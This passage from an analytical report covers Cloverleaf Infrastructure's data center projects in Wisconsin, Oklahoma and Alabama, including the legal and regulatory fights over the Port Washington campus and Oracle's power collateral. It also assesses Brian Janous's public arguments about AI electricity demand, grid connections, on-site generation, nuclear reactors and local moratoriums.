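Both descriptions can be true. The money comes from taxes on the campus, but if Vantage would have built there anyway, the city, county and schools could have had those taxes years earlier. The group argued in its complaint that the project did not need a subsidy, but nobody outside Vantage can know whether that is true. Judge Adam Gerol dismissed the suit in September 2026 (Schulz, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*), and the group said it would try other routes,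 including complaints to the state.

Opponents had more success with a referendum on April 7, 2026, when 66% of voters approved an ordinance that requires a public vote on any future TID of at least $10 million. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, reported that backers saw it as a model for other towns. Critics, including a local realtors' association, said it would deter developers of all kinds, and business groups sued the city to block it. The city told the court that it also had doubts about whether the ordinance was legal. A judge upheld it on October 19, according to Miston (2026), in *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*.

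The ordinance does not affect Lighthouse, but it could affect the rest of Vantage's land, because a second phase that needed another large TID would require voter approval.

In July 2026 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources for approving permits without a full environmental impact statement. Redman (2026), in *Environmental Groups Sue DNR Over Port Washington Data Center Review*, reported the group's allegation that the agency backed down after Vantage said the requirement would "kill the project". The agency did carry out a shorter analysis. It declined to comment on the suit.

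In the latest ruling, a judge found that the city had failed to respond properly to a neighbor's request for records about the data center and awarded the neighbor damages, as Gaul (2026) reported on December 3 in *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*.

None of this has stopped the work. Construction was under way when Lansing visited in August, after arrests at council meetings and an attempt to recall an official from office (Lansing, 2026, *Wisconsin versus AI Goliath Part II*).

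### Who guarantees the power bill

The most expensive dispute was about electricity, and it began after Cloverleaf had handed over the site. We Energies, the local utility, has to invest heavily to serve the campus. If Oracle left early, the utility's other customers could have to pay for equipment they didn't need. In 2026 the Wisconsin Public Service Commission set rules that require data center companies to put up collateral against this risk, in an amount that depends partly on the company's credit rating.

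Oracle sued Wisconsin regulators in June and said the requirements could push the project out of the state (Kaeding, 2026, *Oracle Sues Wisconsin Regulators Over Data Center Financing Rules*). The commission refused to loosen them. Oracle then said it might have to post $7 billion, nearly half the announced cost of the campus (Stan, 2026, *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub*). Around the same time, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating.

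Scott Lauber, chief executive of the utility's parent company, told investors in late July that he was confident Oracle would provide the collateral. The utility said the project was on schedule. Oracle dropped its suit in August (Kiefer, 2026, *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*).

Raman (2026), in *Oracle's Wisconsin Data Center Unmasked*, cited a data provider's warning that the campus faced years of delay because the developer of a $1.4 billion transmission line had to restart its approval process. Such a delay would be serious for a site whose main selling point was power by a known date. But the article is polemical and gives the campus's capacity as 500 MW, and no stronger source confirms the delay.

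### Nvidia's stake

On August 21, 2026, Cloverleaf announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had bought a minority stake in it. Neither company disclosed the price. Singh's *Nvidia invests in data center developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was expected to invest several hundred million dollars, at least about as much as Cloverleaf raised in 2024. Cloverleaf also said it had delivered "multiple" gigawatt-scale projects in North America.

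Nvidia's interest makes sense because it can sell only as many chips as data centers can hold, and its newest systems need liquid cooling and more power than many older buildings can supply. The Next Web's *Nvidia has bought into a third land and power company this month* named the other two companies as SB Energy and Lancium. The Information's *Nvidia is Using Land and Electricity Deals* described the purchases as a race to secure space for Nvidia's hardware before its rivals could.

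As part of the deal, Cloverleaf is adopting Nvidia's DSX designs, which specify how much power, cooling and space a given amount of computing needs. One part, DSX Flex, lets a data center cut its workload or switch to on-site batteries and generators when the grid is short of power. Janous had been arguing for something like this since Cheyenne. Nvidia's stake could complicate Cloverleaf's position, because some customers it wants, such as Google and Amazon, design chips that compete with Nvidia's. The companies have not said whether the deal limits whom Cloverleaf can sell to.

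### Oklahoma and Alabama

In May 2026 Cloverleaf asked the city of Piedmont, Oklahoma, to annex and rezone 633 acres for Project Open Sky. *Cloverleaf Proposes 633-Acre Data Center Project in Canadian County* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes a plan for six data center buildings and a substation. The project tracker Cleanview lists it at 500 MW. Cloverleaf said it would pay for any power or transmission upgrades so that the project would not raise local electricity rates. That commitment does not specify who would build or own the power plants.

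Cloverleaf held an open house and said it does not require non-disclosure agreements, perhaps because news of the talks in Port Washington had got out before any announcement. Some residents opposed the project anyway.

Its project in Lowndes County, Alabama, called Project Red Clay, is further along and covers about 800 acres of farmland near Montgomery. Like most of Alabama, the county has no planning or zoning authority, so Cloverleaf could buy land and begin development without zoning approval, which gave residents less chance to influence the plans. In Route Fifty's *Lowndes County residents demand transparency in hyperscale data center development* (2026), one campaigner complained that the only information came from a website run by the developer. The county commission did have to vote on tax breaks, and it approved a 20-year abatement by three votes to two. Walter (2026) reported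 the resulting criticism in *Tax break for Lowndes County data center draws backlash*.

On November 4 Lambda, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, announced that it would build on the site. *Lambda announces $33.1 billion AI data center in Lowndes County* (Gallagher, 2026) reported an estimated investment of $33.1 billion and more than $1.6 billion in revenue for the county's schools through 2049. Lambda expects to support about 225 permanent jobs. Vantage and Oracle promised more than 1,000 at Lighthouse, a campus with roughly the same power capacity, so probably either the companies counted jobs differently or one forecast is far off.

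Lambda said it would pay the full cost of the power and grid equipment the campus needs, and it and Cloverleaf are jointly funding a $10 million community benefits agreement. Construction should start in early 2027 and take up to five years, but Alabama Power still needs regulators' approval to supply the site.

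## What Janous argues in public about AI and electricity, and who disagrees

Janous became a regular commentator soon after he founded Cloverleaf. In April 2024 he explained data-center power to a financial audience on Odd Lots, and the same year he went on Hidden Forces to discuss how demand could outgrow supply and raise household bills. That October he published an essay, "The Watt-Bit Spread", on LinkedIn. The phrase caught on enough that Watt It Takes based an episode on it a year later.

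His most frequent interviewer is Shayle Kann, a friend who hosts Latitude Media's podcast Catalyst and invests in energy startups at Energy Impact Partners. Janous appeared on Catalyst at least four times between mid-2024 and late summer 2026. Kann agrees with him about a lot, so his objections are notable. Both men have a stake in the subject. Kann's firm, for example, has invested in Form Energy, whose long-duration batteries Janous often cites.

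### The price of power and the watt-bit spread

The name "watt-bit spread" adapts "spark spread," a power-trading term for the difference between what a gas plant earns for its electricity and what it pays for the gas. If a plant burns $25 of gas to make 1 MWh and sells it for $40, the spark spread is $15. A wide spread encourages companies to build more gas plants. The watt-bit spread is the gap between what electricity costs a data center and the value of the computing it enables. Janous told Latitude Media that this gap had grown very wide while the price of electricity had barely moved, so utilities had no signal to build faster.

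At the Lighthouse campus in Port Washington, for example, the computing equipment will draw up to 902 MW. At 90% use, it would consume about 7.1 million MWh a year (902 MW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours). At an assumed price of $60 per MWh, that electricity would cost $427 million a year, less than 3% of the $15 billion-plus that the companies plan to invest. If the price doubled, the owners might accept paying another $427 million a year rather than wait three years to open.

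In late 2024, Janous estimated the full cost of a data center, including chips, at about $25 million per MW. At that rate, 902 MW would cost $22.6 billion. Spread over five years, because chips age quickly, that is about $4.5 billion a year, more than ten times the electricity bill.

So electricity is a small part of the cost. The width of the spread depends on what customers will pay for the computing, and no one has published that for Lighthouse. Kann asked whether the AI race might be inflating the value, and mentioned that the venture capital firm Sequoia had asked how technology companies would ever earn back some $600 billion of planned investment. Janous answered that demand for computing would exceed the available power through at least 2030. He doesn't expect more efficient chips to ease the shortage. He told Latitude Media that if a company had found 3 GW and Nvidia then doubled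 the efficiency of its chips, the company would still use 3 GW and do twice as much computing.

Janous's remedy is to let data centers pay to be connected sooner. A utility sells electricity in 2027 for the same price as in 2030, so it gains little by connecting a customer early or keeping spare transformers in stock. Under what Janous calls an "advanced grid tariff", a data center would pay higher demand charges, the part of the bill based on its maximum draw. The utility would spend the money on equipment that frees up capacity quickly, such as batteries and line sensors. He compares the idea to green tariffs, which let a large customer pay extra for power from a particular clean plant, as Google did with geothermal power in Nevada. No advanced grid tariff existed when Latitude Media wrote about the idea.

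Kann objected that power plants and transmission lines last 20 to 40 years. If a utility needs several years to build them and the shortage ends around 2030, it would collect the higher price for two or three years and then have decades of costs left to recover. Janous replied that customers would pay the premium only for early delivery, and that data centers rarely shut down, so the utility would keep them as ordinary customers afterward.

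This is a good answer for batteries and sensors, which are quick to install and fairly cheap. It is weaker for a power plant, because it depends on the data center being built and staying in operation. In 2024 American Electric Power reported about 80 GW of requests from large customers. Janous was confident only that the real demand was above 10 GW.

Janous also argues that data centers should lower household bills, because a grid has large fixed costs and a customer that runs day and night helps pay for them. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 TWh, so each MWh carries $100 of those costs. A new data center buys another 7 TWh. If serving it adds $500 million a year, the fixed cost per MWh falls to $88. If serving it adds $1 billion, that cost rises to $118, and households pay more unless the data center covers the difference. His argument is sound only when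 the new costs are modest or the tariff assigns them to the data center.

Kann described a colleague's argument that a data center can lower rates in its own area while the national building boom raises them everywhere, by driving up the price of transformers, gas turbines and natural gas. By 2026 Janous agreed, but he told Latitude Media that the industry had enough money to shield people from much of this, for instance with bill credits. He still expects growth to be good for rates in the long run, and said electricity prices did not rise for 100 years as the grid expanded. In fact, US prices rose sharply in the 1970s. Neither he nor Kann cited data on actual bills.

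States have started to make data centers pay more, though mainly to protect other customers rather than to let data centers pay for faster grid connections. New York wants developers to contribute to grid upgrades, and Pennsylvania requires them to fund their own energy infrastructure.

A premium for early power would benefit Cloverleaf, which sells early power. Janous also wants utilities to require proof that a developer can raise billions before it gets a place in the queue. At some utilities, a place cost only $10,000. The requirement would protect the public from speculative projects and also remove many of Cloverleaf's smaller rivals.

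### Grid connection or on-site power

Many developers facing a five-to-seven-year wait for a grid connection have decided to generate their own electricity, usually from gas. Janous thinks this is mostly a mistake, and argued this in a 2025 podcast interview with Latitude Media. Another podcast, Paces' *Orchestrating Power for Data Centers with Brian Janous of Cloverleaf*, covers what it calls "behind-the-meter hype".

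Janous argues that a utility is short of power only at peak demand, so it can serve a data center that runs all the time without the new, always-running plant that people assume is necessary. Batteries can help cover the peaks by moving power from one hour to another, and better transmission lines can bring it from elsewhere. A data center can also use its own backup equipment at the peak, as Microsoft arranged in Cheyenne.

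An off-grid site has to provide the reliability it would otherwise get from the grid. Janous gives the example of a data center with 100 MW of computing. Cooling and other overhead raise the power it needs to 120 MW, and spare generators raise the capacity it has to install to about 150 MW, yet it might use only 90 MW on average. At about $2,700 per kilowatt of generating capacity, he estimates that the power would cost $150 to $200 per MWh, while a grid-connected neighbor in Texas could buy it wholesale for around $20.

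Those figures look too pessimistic. The 150 MW plant would cost about $405 million. If repaying investors takes 10% of that each year, the capital cost is about $51 per MWh, and fuel and maintenance might add $40. The total would approach $150 only if the plant were idle much more of the time or investors wanted their money back faster. The $20 figure also excludes the cost of delivering the power, as Janous acknowledged. On-site power is probably still more expensive, but by less than he suggests.

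Kann then used the watt-bit spread to challenge Janous, arguing that if computing is worth so much more than electricity, a company should be willing to overpay for on-site power that comes sooner. Janous conceded that in many cases it would. Even at $150 per MWh, electricity for a campus like Lighthouse would cost about $1.1 billion a year, still far less than the equipment.

His better objection is that on-site gas may not be quick, because gas turbines have long waiting lists and pipelines get congested too. He likes to say that a site that leaves the power grid for gas has just joined a different grid.

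The projects built so far offer some support to both sides. xAI ran its Memphis data center on generators because it did not want to wait. In McKinsey's *The AI infrastructure of the future*, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said the company had built a 350 MW gas plant for a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe had picked the area for its surplus wind power and added gas for reliability and speed. The plant could cover less than a third of the load, so the project is closer to the mix of grid and on-site power that Janous accepts than to going off-grid. He told Kann that it made sense to add generation at a site where the utility could supply, say, 300 of the 500 MW needed.

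In 2026 Janous cited a more extreme case, a 1 GW data center that someone at the turbine maker GE Vernova had told him needed 2.6 GW of generators, batteries and other equipment. If equipment shortages are pushing up everyone's bills, he argued, buying more equipment for each data center makes the problem worse. He therefore worries about states telling developers to "bring your own generation" if they mean generation on site. For a project in Oklahoma, he said, Cloverleaf is arranging all the wind, solar and storage and handing the package to a small municipal utility, which will supply the data center.

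Kann is more optimistic than Janous about remote sites. He asked why developers shouldn't put large data centers in the emptiest parts of the Southwest, with their own solar and gas, if communities and utilities keep refusing them. Janous doubted that this would remove much of the opposition, because a developer still needs land and permits. Kann's argument is stronger here, since fewer neighbors should mean fewer objections. Janous had made a better point in 2024, when he warned that developers would run out of construction workers if they built too many remote projects at once. Crusoe had about 5,800 people on site each day in Abilene, a city of about 120,000, and it would have to house all of them if it built in an empty desert.

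Janous himself raised a serious weakness in his plan, telling Kann, "This is where my argument maybe falls apart." Combining batteries, sensors and flexible customers means working with about 3,000 US utilities and several regional grid operators, each with its own rules on what counts as capacity, while a gas plant needs only one company to decide to build it.

Janous bases his case for flexible demand on a paper by the energy researcher Tyler Norris, which he says supports his view that the grid's problem is peak demand. The sacrifice could be small, since cutting demand for 40 hours a year would affect less than 0.5% of the year's hours. But data center operators want to keep their expensive chips busy, and one told Janous it would rather shut down for a planned week than for a few hours every afternoon. He has called the idea of AI training as a highly flexible load "a little bit overblown".

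Another option is to pay other customers to use less electricity when demand peaks, which the industry calls a virtual power plant. Janous said in 2025 that Cloverleaf was close to doing this on a couple of projects, though nobody had done it at scale.

These views also fit his business. Cloverleaf sells grid-connected sites, and Janous joined the boards of LineVision and VEIR, which sell equipment for the kind of grid he describes. On the evidence, he is right that a grid connection is usually the cheaper way to power a data center over decades, but he has not yet shown that his combination of measures is faster than gas.

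### Small nuclear reactors

Janous is more dismissive of on-site nuclear power. Technology companies have funded and promoted small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce up to about 300 MW and which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. Janous told Data Center Dynamics in 2024 that "no one's actually ever built an SMR."

Taken literally, that was wrong. Russia's floating plant Akademik Lomonosov, with two 35 MW reactors, has supplied electricity to the Arctic town of Pevek since the end of 2019. China's HTR-PM, whose two small reactors drive one turbine of about 200 MW, entered commercial operation in December 2023.

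He was more careful on Odd Lots that year, saying that the United States had no SMR it could build "predictably on time, on budget", a claim that two state-backed plants abroad don't contradict. He also said that China and South Korea regularly build full-size reactors at an attractive cost, while the United States has lost its suppliers and experienced managers.

By 2025 Janous saw no credible case for on-site nuclear power at data centers in the next couple of decades. He argued that operators would want to watch a new type of reactor run for perhaps ten years before they relied on it to power a $20 billion building. Kann agreed, adding that in most places a grid connection would come sooner than the reactor. Both men are optimistic about new reactors that feed the grid.

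### The forecast of moratoriums

In April 2024 Janous warned on Odd Lots that the limits on data centers in Dublin, Singapore and Amsterdam could spread to the United States. Later that year he told Data Center Dynamics that more moratoriums were "inevitable" and that the industry was not taking the risk seriously.

He was soon proved right. A tracker cited in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) counted 28 local measures, from regulations to moratoriums, by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026).

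New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers on July 14, 2026. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that the order lasts up to a year and covers projects that need more than 50 MW. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that large projects seeking over 12 GW were waiting for connections there. It adds that Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026) reported that a stricter New York law was on its way to the governor in early December.

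Texas halted new data-center connections until its grid operator completed an audit (McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026). Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, a request DCD called a de facto moratorium (*Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*). In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt (Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction*, 2026).

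In the November elections, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, approving five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Most of these contests were in places where data centers were already an issue, so they are not a national sample. But an October poll found that 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could act (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

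Janous was less accurate about the reason. In 2024 he imagined a governor who, short of electricity, would supply a car factory with 1,500 jobs before a data center with far fewer. He also said that "everyone loves what data centers do" and just didn't want to live beside one. Strain on the grid did play a part, for example in New York, but much of the pressure has come from residents and voters, many of whom object to AI as well as to the buildings.

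### What Janous says about AI itself

By 2026 Janous had changed his explanation of why people oppose data centers. He said people put up with a car factory because they like cars, but many now dislike both the data center and what it does. He blames AI companies for failing to explain how the technology will improve ordinary life beyond "chatbots and, you know, slop memes". He expects large benefits in medicine and materials science. He reads Politico's polls as showing that opinion began to drop sharply in September 2025, with no single disaster to explain it.

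Janous also thinks people misjudge data centers. He says that newer cooling systems recirculate their water and that a town can do well from data centers over time. He cites Quincy, Washington, where Microsoft built close to a gigawatt of data centers over almost 20 years and the town got a new school and much lower unemployment. He admits that building the same amount in 18 months is bound to alarm people.

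Better design doesn't seem to be enough to overcome opposition to data centers. *How to build a more flexible, quieter, less obnoxious data center* (Roberts, 2026) describes Verrus, a company that uses batteries in place of diesel generators, recirculates its cooling water and runs quieter equipment. Both of its proposed sites still face fierce opposition. This supports Janous's view that facts alone will not win people over, but he is too quick to treat the remaining opposition as emotion. Residents of Port Washington had a practical reason for distrust, because Cloverleaf could not bind the buyer to its plans.

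Janous rejects "the job displacement narrative", the common fear that AI will take people's jobs, arguing that every technology since the wheel has ended up creating more prosperity. He accepts that some workers will lose out and wants regulation and retraining to help them. He also allows that some technology could in theory be the first to break the pattern. The history supports him as far as it goes, but earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people plenty of others to move to, which AI may not do. His argument also barely addresses how long the workers who lose out would have to wait to benefit, which matters to voters worried about their jobs.

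The backlash has made him more willing to consider ideas he used to dismiss. Around 2016, one of his staff at Microsoft put a small model of a data center in a fish tank. Microsoft's researchers took up the idea and sank a working data center off California, then a larger one in the North Sea. Janous had thought it pointless, since building on land is easier and technicians can reach the equipment without diving. In 2026, when Kann brought up Panthalassa, a company working on data centers at sea, he said, "Maybe there actually is an argument for doing this." He still expects the vast majority of data centers to be on land in 2030, and he is just as doubtful about how far data centers in space can scale. He thinks that if location doesn't matter, companies may look abroad first, perhaps to unused industrial sites in Mexico.

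Janous is more favorable toward small data centers spread across many sites. He compares them to marginal oil wells, which become worth drilling when the oil price is high enough. But even his most desperate customers tell him they want at least 50 MW in one place.

Janous bases this on a longer forecast of scarcity than he gave in 2024, when he expected power to be more abundant by 2032. He now thinks the shortage could last into the early 2030s, partly because local opposition will stop many planned projects. If so, utilities would have longer to collect a premium for early power, which would weaken Kann's objection to the tariff. A longer shortage would also raise the value of any sites Cloverleaf has already had approved, even as new ones become harder to find.
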